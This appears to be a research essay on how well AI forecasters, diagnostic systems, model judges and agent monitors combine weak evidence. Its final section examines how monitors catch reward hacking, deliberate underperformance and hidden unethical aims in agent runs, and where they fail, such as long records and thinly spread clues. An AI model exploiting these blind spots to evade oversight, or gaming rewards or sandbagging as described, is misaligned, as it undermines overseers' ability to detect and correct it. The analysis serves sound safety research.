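ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the two had probably tied. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price, which already combines the evidence of many traders. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A model could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, so they are a weak test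 of whether it can combine evidence itself.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection, that an AI tied to market prices has to change its forecast whenever the market overreacts to striking news. It describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. This is weak evidence, because Good Judgment sells human forecasts and chose the single example itself. But the objection can be tested on a large scale using only a record of how forecasts changed over time.

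### What the model does and what the code does

The simplest bots leave nearly all the weighing of evidence to the language model. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 of its own, which used the same prompt with different models. Software searches for news and puts a summary in the prompt. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about, and then gives a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The software repeats this five times and combines the answers. The model judges how strong the reports are, allows for reports that copy one another, and combines the evidence in ordinary prose, without a program that multiplies likelihood ratios.

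GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring tournament for bots, gathers more material. According to its maker, it runs several news searches and research tools in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Language models then make the forecasts, and code checks their format and combines several runs. The best open-source bot takes the median across models from different companies. It includes Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate less with the other models' forecasts, which makes adding it more useful.

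The code around a model matters more than it used to. The best single-prompt bot came second of 96 in spring 2025 but 18th of 173 a year later. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good surrounding code helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Most winners combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and limit how extreme it can be.

However, a median, like an average, reduces noise but doesn't add up evidence. If two runs each start at 50% and find a different, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 3, both answer 75%. The median is also 75%, but the two clues together justify 90%. Recalibration can compensate by pushing forecasts toward 0% or 100%, but it makes the same correction when both runs found the same clue and 75% was already right.

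Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this either. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. Many of the added bots were presumably weaker, and bots that use the same models and news services probably share mistakes, which taking the median can't remove.

The best evidence that the model's own reasoning matters comes from eight pairs of Metaculus bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned. The bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, it averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, while the bot that reasoned less averaged 4.6. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 0.4%, although the pairs answered the same questions and so are not fully independent. Both bots in a pair had the same background knowledge and the same news service,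 so neither can explain the gain. The bots that reasoned more may have combined the clues better, or they may have paid closer attention to the exact wording of the question.

De Neufville thinks that the main advantage of AI forecasters is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. It can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, where a person would have to rely on judgment. De Neufville also finds that AI systems sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. Their research can still give them an advantage despite these errors, because a forecaster who starts from the right historical frequency often needs to adjust it only a little, and getting a small adjustment wrong does limited harm.

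### Five physicians played by one model

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and an accompanying paper in *Science* present MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that also searches for its own evidence. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step simulations. A physician or an AI starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model has the case file and reveals a finding only on request. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

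In DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the system, one language model plays five physicians:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and reorders it as findings arrive.
- The second chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that distinguish between the leading diagnoses.
- The third looks for evidence against the favourite.
- The other two control costs and check the reasoning for contradictions.

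The language model does the weighing here too. The fixed roles mainly make it return to findings that its favourite diagnosis leaves unexplained.

One patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 without the panel focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. GPT-5 can surely list the symptoms of scurvy, so it seems to have failed because it didn't combine the clues, not because it lacked medical knowledge. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the panel helps in this way.

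Knowledge contributes to the result. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians without reference works scored 22%, and those with them scored 36%. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added a further gain. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in a hospital such cases usually go to specialists or teams. The comparison therefore can't show that MAI-DxO combines findings better than a physician who knows as much about rare diseases.

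The choice of cases also affects the score, because journals publish unusual cases and a system that readily suspects rare diseases will do well on them. Suppose the findings together favour scurvy over everything else by a factor of 1,000. If the prior probability of scurvy is 1 in 100, the findings raise it to 91%, but if the prior is 1 in 10,000, they raise it to only 9%. A system could therefore give scurvy too high a prior for ordinary practice without losing points in the simulation. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston, where common diseases should make up a much larger share of cases than in the journal.

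### How much should one finding change a diagnosis?

Script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess clinical reasoning, examine single updates. Each question names a possible diagnosis and one new finding. The candidate says whether the finding makes the diagnosis much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2). A panel of experienced physicians answers the same questions, and their answers determine the score:

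credit = panel members who gave this answer / panel members who gave the most popular answer

If six of ten physicians choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) tested ten models on 750 such questions. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. The models often did as well as medical students, but not as well as senior residents or fully trained physicians. They chose the extreme answers too often and rarely chose 0. Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may do better.

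The test measures agreement with physicians, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's updates are the wrong size. If physicians revise their opinions too little, as people usually do in experiments with strong evidence, a model that answers +2 could be closer to the correct likelihood ratio than the panel. The scale also has no fixed meaning, so one physician may call a ratio of 3 "much more likely" while another reserves the phrase for a ratio of 20. The shortage of zeros is stronger evidence of error, because it suggests that models treat nearly irrelevant findings as informative. If a model gave ten irrelevant findings a ratio of 1.2 each, all in favour of the same disease, it would wrongly raise the odds of that disease about sixfold.

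One research project shows the same contrast between good diagnoses and weaker probability judgements. According to Medical Brief's summary of their April 2026 *Science* paper, Brodeur, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues compared a language model with hundreds of physicians in five experiments, and then with experts' second opinions on real emergency patients. In their preliminary version of December 2024, they found that OpenAI's o1-preview produced better lists of possible diagnoses than earlier models but was no better at estimating probabilities.

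### Right answers from wrong updates

A diagnosis is correct if the right disease is ranked most probable, by any margin. Suppose three independent findings bear on whether a patient has disease A or B. Two favour A by factors of 3 and 2, and one favours B by a factor of 1.5, so together they favour A by a factor of 4. The table shows the probability of A for a system whose updates, measured in log-odds, are all half the correct size, the correct size, or twice the correct size.

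| Size of each update | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 18% |
| Correct | 80% | 31% |
| Double | 94% | 64% |

With an even prior, all three systems choose A, so counting correct diagnoses doesn't distinguish them. With a prior of 10%, the system with doubled updates chooses the wrong disease. Letting systems order medical tests hides such errors further, because a decisive result, such as a very low vitamin C level, outweighs the earlier findings however the system weighed them.

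Metaculus's score penalizes badly sized updates, but the contest may be too small to reveal them. Against an opponent who correctly says 80%, a forecaster who says 67% loses 4.4 points per question on average, and one who says 94% loses 11.5. The 4.4-point loss is smaller than the margin of error in the summer contest. The professionals are not perfect either, so the two teams could tie even if both regularly updated too little. Errors in judging the evidence can also cancel errors in combining it, as in the fraud example with half-sized updates, and recalibration can remove part of the error that remains.

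Conditional forecasts would test the updates more directly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists them among the open challenges for AI and gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If a model puts the chance of a victory at 40%, and the chance of a crash at 15% if the Democrats win and 10% if they don't, its overall probability of a crash must be 12%. This checks only consistency, so to measure accuracy, researchers would have to score many conditional forecasts whose conditions came true.

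A second test uses forecasts that a model revises as news arrives, and requires no likelihood ratios at all. A rational forecaster's changes are unpredictable and therefore uncorrelated. If the forecast starts at p and the event's outcome eventually moves it to 0 or 1, then

average sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 30%, the sum of squared changes should average 0.21. Suppose the forecast rises to 60% on a striking headline, falls back to 30% and ends at 0 when the event doesn't happen. The sum is then 0.27. One such case isn't a problem, but an average above 0.21 over many such forecasts would mean the forecaster changes its forecasts too much. Checking that average would test Good Judgment's objection on more than one example, although a model could still pass if it overreacted to some news and underreacted to other news.

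Neither test fully separates pooling from knowledge, since a model that doesn't know what bleeding gums suggest can't give them the right weight. Researchers could reduce differences in knowledge by giving every participant the same file and the same table of likelihood ratios, estimated from real patients. They could then remove findings at random and check whether each answer changes by the amount the table implies. It is important to vary the file for the same case. When AI systems predicted the matches of a sports tournament from briefing dossiers, they did worst on the closest matches, which had the richest dossiers. Close matches are hard to predict however much a forecaster knows, so this result doesn't show that the systems failed to use the evidence. Comparing forecasts of the same match from a short and a long dossier would show whether the additional evidence helped.

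## Do model judges combine many considerations into a sound verdict?

Developers rely on model judges to rank their systems and select training data. To decide which of two answers is better, a judge has to combine many small considerations, such as a factual slip, a clearer explanation or a missing warning. Often there is nothing definitive to check its verdict against, whereas a forecast can be checked against later events and a diagnosis against a laboratory test.

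In pairwise comparison, a judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or, in some tests, declares a tie. Each difference between the answers is a piece of evidence, and the judge weighs them all at once. In itemised scoring, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion in a list, often called a rubric. A program can then add up the verdicts using weights that a person has chosen, so the model has to combine evidence only within each criterion. In some set-ups, the judge also gives an overall verdict.

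### Swapping the answers

The order of two answers says nothing about their quality, so a sound judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first. To measure position bias, researchers run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the bias from the judgement with a simple formula. Let q be the judge's preference for answer A because of its content, and b its preference for whichever answer comes first. Its total preference for the first answer is then

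with A first: q + b

with B first: −q + b

Half the sum of the two results gives b, and half their difference gives q.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, had them compare pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question. All the judges had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that later studies found that swapping the order of the two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts across a range of models.

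Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better answer, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows seven of the judges. The "lean" is how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench | Correct, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
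| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 3.8 points | 2.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.4 | 2.2% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 8.3 | 10.5% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 1.3 | 19.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.7 | 25.3% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 4.7 | 38.0% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 19.2 | 36.7% | 65% |

GPT-5.4-mini often changed its verdict although it hardly leaned towards either position overall. Its bias may differ from pair to pair, or its verdicts may be partly random. When *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated comparisons without swapping anything, two judges changed 3% to 8% of their verdicts, so the lowest rates in the table may not reflect position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a heavily biased judge, gave nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison in the same order, so repetition alone would have made it look reliable.

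Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. In a later comparison of 15 model judges, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was the most stable when the answers were swapped.

The size and direction of the bias also depend on the material. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained adverts. When the order of the answers was swapped, the judges' verdicts were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most stable judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second of two summaries in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost neutral, so no single correction would suit every judge.

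### Why close comparisons suffer most

In log-odds, position acts like one more piece of evidence that always favours the same slot. Suppose it multiplies the odds of the first answer by 1.5, the same factor as one of the faint fraud clues. The table shows the judge's probability that A is better.

| Content favours A by a factor of | A first | A second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | 82% | 67% |
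| 20 | 97% | 93% |

The bias is equally strong in every row, but it changes the verdict only in the first row, where the evidence is weaker than the bias. A judge can therefore look unbiased on a test with clear winners and still decide close cases by position.

Experiments mostly agree that the order of the options affects a judge's verdict most when the choice is close. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a study by Shi and colleagues which found that position bias was strongest when the answers were of similar quality. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found that a model comparing scientific papers was more consistent when reviewers' scores for the papers were further apart, but the relationship was weak. Li, Miao and colleagues provide clearer evidence with JEV, a commercial judge that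 returns probabilities without any text. Swapping the order changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs. JEV was at least 90% confident in only 3 of those verdicts, although it was that confident about roughly 70% of all pairs.

How close two answers are in quality also depends on the judge. A judge that can solve a JudgeBench problem will rate the right answer well above the wrong one, but a judge that can't will rate two plausible solutions about equally, and their position can then decide the verdict. This would explain why the most accurate judges in Norman and colleagues' table changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while the least accurate changed many more.

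*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges were right on 47% to 51% of the JudgeBench pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed their verdict. A figure near 50% is expected, because a judge that chooses A in one order and B in the other is right exactly once. More worryingly, the judges were right on only 60% to 69% of the remaining pairs, so a verdict that stays the same after a swap can easily be wrong.

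Model judges can give style too much weight relative to correctness. Li, Miao and colleagues used pairs from RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in several writing styles. JEV chose the right answer 85% of the time when both answers had the same style, but 77% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 92% to 90% on the same comparison, so strong judges can largely resist this effect.

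### One overall verdict or a list of criteria

If a judge weighs its considerations consistently, its overall verdict should agree with the weighted sum of its verdicts on each criterion. No published study appears to have tested this directly. The closest is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers and compared them with those of twelve model judges. The criteria were relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

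Such a test would need a lot of data, because people preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another in only 225 comparisons. In the rest, any positive weights produce the same result, so a judge could agree with the weighted sum even if it weighed truthfulness against naturalness very badly.

The human verdicts also suggest that itemised scoring can lose weak evidence. People declared a tie on safety in 95% of comparisons, on truthfulness in 72% and on relevance in 43%, but on overall quality in only 14%. They may have considered things that weren't on the list, or differences too small to mention under any single criterion. Suppose four independent criteria each multiply the odds in favour of answer A by 1.3. Each alone gives A a probability of 57%, which a judge might reasonably call a tie. Combining the four verdicts would then also give a tie, even though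 the four criteria together give A a probability of 74%. Asking for graded verdicts instead of a winner or a tie would preserve more of this evidence.

### When one impression spreads

A list of criteria helps only if the judge assesses them separately. In what psychologists call the halo effect, a strong impression on one criterion influences scores on the others. For example, a teacher might give an essay a high mark for its argument because it is well written, which counts the quality of the writing twice. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one whose verdict on a criterion stays the same regardless of which other criteria accompany it.

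*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in twelve models that marked essays. Good essays tend to be good in several respects, so the study removed the part of the correlation between criteria that came from real differences in quality. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. By the formula for related reports, five criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 provide only as much evidence as 2.4 independent ones. Human raters did no better on two sets of essays where they used the same marking scheme as the models. The models' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

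Mikhailov and colleagues found no benefit from judging each criterion in a separate request, a common recommendation that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows in its main runs. They scored agreement with people out of 100, giving equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie". Separate requests lowered the average score by 0.2 points when judges gave only verdicts. The drop was 3.0 points when judges also gave reasons, and all twelve scored worse.

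This result doesn't settle whether judging the criteria separately removes the halo effect, because one person judged all five criteria for each pair. If that person's impression of one criterion affected their judgment of another, a model with the same fault would agree with that person more than a model without it. A better test would have different people judge different criteria.

The order of the criteria also changes the scores when a model judges several at once, according to a study by Xu and colleagues that Mikhailov and colleagues cite. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from one fixed order of a scoring guide with rankings from a balanced set of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked answer differed in 21% to 38% of cases. Such reversals are more likely when scores are close, because a tiny change can then alter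 the ranking.

Readers can rarely tell from a model judge's written reasons that it has weighed the criteria badly. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' reasons without the question or the answers, and asked which verdict the reasons supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human verdict, people said its reasons supported its own verdict in 87% of cases and the human one in 2%.

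### Nine judges, two votes

Several unreliable judges might correct one another, but only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed even more often when both were wrong.

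Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, 6% of the answers they agree on would be wrong. That share rises to 10% if they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, which is the rate from Kim and colleagues.

Models also tend to fail on the same questions, which makes their agreement worth even less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes was

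9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable but less popular readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity isn't the main explanation, because the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose between a good answer and a bad one. Reasoning largely fixed the errors in counting coin tosses, but it did not help here, and it raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

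*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. The table shows its results for 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
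| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet together they provide less than one and a half independent votes. Adding the five small models to the six stronger ones makes the panel more independent and slightly more accurate, but those three alone still do better on this test, partly because a majority vote gives every judge equal weight. A judge that is right 92% of the time provides a likelihood ratio of 11.5, while one that is right 66% of the time provides 1.9. One strong judge should therefore outweigh three weak ones, even if all four are independent. On a second test, about safety, the strong models are less accurate and the panel of eleven does best.

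Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between AI systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when they treated every vote as independent, but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

### Judges that never saw the evidence

All the judges on a panel will make the same mistake if none of them sees the decisive evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

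Weighing the evidence better would not have helped the judge in its first three attempts, because the reply contained no sign of the error. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of missing evidence by giving the same judges the same claims with and without the source document. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, so guessing scores 50%. The worst of the three judges scored higher with the source (77.5%) than the best did without it (58.7%), although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

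This comparison can help diagnose a bad verdict. If the judge corrects the verdict after seeing the missing material, the problem was the evidence; otherwise, the judge misread or misweighed what it had. Kumar and colleagues found a failure of the second kind in judges checking news summaries. Giving the judges the original article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that identified a real error, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Extra information shouldn't make a sound reasoner worse on average. The judges may have treated differences from the reference as mistakes, although many different summaries of an article can be correct.

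Irrelevant text did less harm. When the source was hidden among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and the judge did almost as well with the most relevant 11% of the source as with all of it. But checking a claim often requires only one passage, so we can't learn much from these results about how judges combine many weak clues.

A judge can also lack evidence because it hasn't done the reasoning needed to produce it. Given the same text, JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra at judging the quality of chat answers, but 14 points less accurate on mathematics and 28 points less accurate on logic puzzles. To find the error in a proof, a judge has to check the steps, and until it does, it can only weigh how convincing the proof looks.

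Missing evidence does more harm when an AI system acts on the verdict. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers to requests with strict requirements, such as a word limit. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. The revised answers met 87% when the models were simply told to revise, but only 70% when they received feedback from a judge that had not seen the request. Most judges in practice have more information than that, but the damage was nearly as great when the judge saw everything in the request except the requirements.

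## Do monitors notice a pattern that no single step reveals?

A judge compares finished answers, while a monitor reads the record of what an AI agent did, often over hundreds of steps. Sometimes a single step justifies a flag, as when the agent deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch. In other cases every step has an innocent explanation and only the whole sequence is suspicious, so the monitor has to combine weak evidence. Missing such a pattern counts as an error by the monitor only if the record contains enough evidence to reveal it.

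### How much could any monitor detect?

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates an upper limit. Take all possible records, and compare how probable each one is when the agent behaves well and when it behaves badly. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far these probabilities differ. It is 0 if good and bad conduct produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. The limit applies to balanced accuracy, which gives bad and good runs equal weight:

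balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The limit holds because a monitor's balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the difference between the probability that it flags a record under bad conduct and the probability that it flags one under good conduct. No choice of which records to flag makes that difference larger than TV. A monitor reaches the limit by flagging exactly the records that are more probable under bad conduct. In the fraud example, a login in the small hours occurs in 30% of fraudulent accounts and 20% of honest ones, so TV is 0.1. A monitor that sees only whether such a login occurred can't exceed 55% balanced accuracy, however capable it is.

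Xu tested nine older models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In each record, a user asked an online service for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and received a reply. In the bad records, the reply contained another customer's data. Xu first chose at random, with equal odds, which of two plausible values belonged to the user, so TV was 0. Every model scored about 50%, the best possible result. Xu then replaced a growing share of the leaked values with values of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address, until TV reached 1. At that point, a 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the requested field was always right, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached only 70%.

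Much of this shortfall came from not knowing what to check. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference with TV at 0, as the limit requires. Some of the original errors may have been reasonable, because Xu had originally asked only whether the session was safe to release, and a blood group in an address field could look like a harmless bug. The test also provides little evidence about pooling, because the only clue is one glaring value in a two-line exchange.

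The limit itself does apply when a monitor pools evidence across steps, because a record can have any number of steps. TV grows as independent clues accumulate. Suppose an agent's steps look slightly unusual 20% of the time when it behaves well and 30% of the time when it misbehaves. The table shows the best possible balanced accuracy, which a monitor reaches by counting the unusual steps and flagging runs where they make up more than about a quarter of the total. The last column shows the balanced accuracy of a monitor that flags a run at the first unusual step.

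| Steps in the run | Counting unusual steps | Alarm at the first unusual step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 30 | 74% | 50% |
| 100 | 88% | 50% |
| 300 | 98% | 50% |

The steps in a 300-step run together provide almost conclusive evidence, although no single step provides much. The monitor in the last column can't use this evidence because nearly every run of 30 steps or more contains at least one unusual step, whether or not the agent misbehaves.

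### Steps that each look defensible

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes close to testing for such patterns. It contains 1,000 invented sequences of 5 to 10 steps, in pairs that share a task. One sequence in each pair is honest and the other has a hidden unethical aim. In one unethical sequence, someone wants to reserve PhD places for candidates with ties to certain professors. They publish admission criteria, revise the weights in the scoring guide and discuss how well applicants fit with the faculty. A monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the sequence will end in such a step.

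The benchmark uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged sequences that were bad and the share of bad sequences that were flagged. People scored 0.907, Gemma 3 27B 0.839 and GPT-5.4 0.815. GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but it had also written the sequences. Low scores are easy to misread because a monitor that flags everything gets 0.667 when half the sequences are bad. The smallest Qwen3 model scored exactly that in every domain, and GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.613. People's lead over the best models is uncertain because people judged only a fifth of the sequences and the researchers excluded participants who scored below 0.3.

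The models did worse when the individual steps looked more innocent, which suggests that they rely on cues that stand out in single steps. But they did better when the steps fitted the hidden aim more closely, so they also picked up some of the pattern. Their scores rose as they saw more of each sequence. Combining evidence across steps would produce this rise, but the later steps also looked slightly less innocent than the early ones, which would have the same effect.

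Reasoning lowered the scores of all four Qwen3 models, and the largest model's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the cases they had missed and attributed most of them to trust in formal procedures or to "local myopia", which means judging each step in isolation. With coin tosses, by contrast, reasoning largely fixed the errors. Unlike a coin-toss problem, an admissions procedure doesn't show which details to count. With reasoning, the largest model also missed more of the bad sequences even though its estimates of how likely a bad ending was came closer to people's estimates. It may have weighed the evidence better but required more of it before raising a flag, which could explain part of the drop.

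Models can recognise some patterns that extend over much of a run. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. In the 681 runs that both judges labelled as reward hacking, the steps they cited covered a median of 31% of the run. In 41 of these runs from one task, the judges relied on how the run unfolded rather than on anything visible in the code, and the steps they cited covered 52%. The figures include only cases on which the judges agreed, so they don't measure how many patterns both judges missed.

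Agents that hacked the score also tended to mark more experiments in their logs as worth keeping. Given one hacking run and one honest run under the same conditions, you could tell from this count alone which one hacked about 76% of the time. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) applies the same idea of counting to agents that browse the web. Its monitor keeps 31 running counts, rates and indicators of things like repeated actions, loops and errors, because an agent that repeats a click twenty times may be stuck, even though a single repeat means little.

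A monitor can judge a whole run correctly without finding the pattern. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that focused on an agent's actions could separate harmful from harmless records. But when the harm consisted of several steps, they placed their first flag within the harmful part in only 33% to 50% of the harmful records. A flag before that part is based on steps that were still harmless, and a flag after it comes too late to prevent the harm.

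### Where the evidence lies in a run

How much a monitor needs to pool evidence across steps depends on how that evidence is distributed. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied runs that had failed in ordinary ways, such as customer-service dialogues that left a complaint unresolved and tasks in which an agent used a tool incorrectly. Three models rated, with hindsight, how relevant each turn was to the failure. Depending on the dataset, they rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run.

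This shows that strong clues are rare and come late, but it doesn't show that faint ones are useless. A turn that adds a little evidence would not count as highly relevant, even if the run contained fifty such turns. Baidya and colleagues then trained a small monitor that estimates how much each turn contributes and keeps the largest contributions. When they combined it with a predictor that used the conversation so far, the highest accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support dialogues, but only by about 2 percentage points on two kinds of agent run. A monitor that keeps only the largest contributions would also discard most of the evidence in a run where that evidence is spread over many small contributions.

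If one bad step is enough to spoil a run, it is sensible to judge the run by its strongest clue. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that raises the alarm as soon as any step's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The paper compared it with monitors that use sequential hypothesis testing, which accumulates evidence after every step. On mathematical solutions and conversations with harmful content, the threshold monitor was competitive and raised the alarm earlier, although an accumulating monitor caught more of the bad cases in some tests.

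The comparison doesn't settle the question for faint clues. One wrong step ruins a proof, and each step's score already took the earlier text into account, so the scoring model had combined some of the evidence before the threshold was applied. A fixed threshold also causes more false alarms in longer runs. If each harmless step has a 1% chance of crossing it, independently of the others, about 10% of harmless runs with 10 steps set off an alarm, compared with about 95% of those with 300 steps.

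METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a collection of agent transcripts called MALT. In one small comparison, GPT-4.1 mini scored 553 of them for deception. Of these, 293 were harmless. In the others, the agent had performed below its ability, mostly because a prompt had told it to. The model read each transcript twice, first as a whole and then in blocks of 20 messages. For the second reading, the highest block score became the transcript's score. In three categories, reading in blocks caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that the model had missed when it read the whole transcript. In two other categories, with 70 transcripts in total, the model caught nothing either way.

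Scoring blocks separately probably helped because the evidence in those three categories was concentrated in a few messages, and the monitor no longer had to read them among hundreds of others. But the highest block score can't reflect a pattern that no single block reveals.

Current models miss harmful actions more often in very long records than in short ones, even when the action is obvious on its own. *Paranoid Monitors* also found that in long records, monitors can give harmless runs higher suspicion scores than bad ones.

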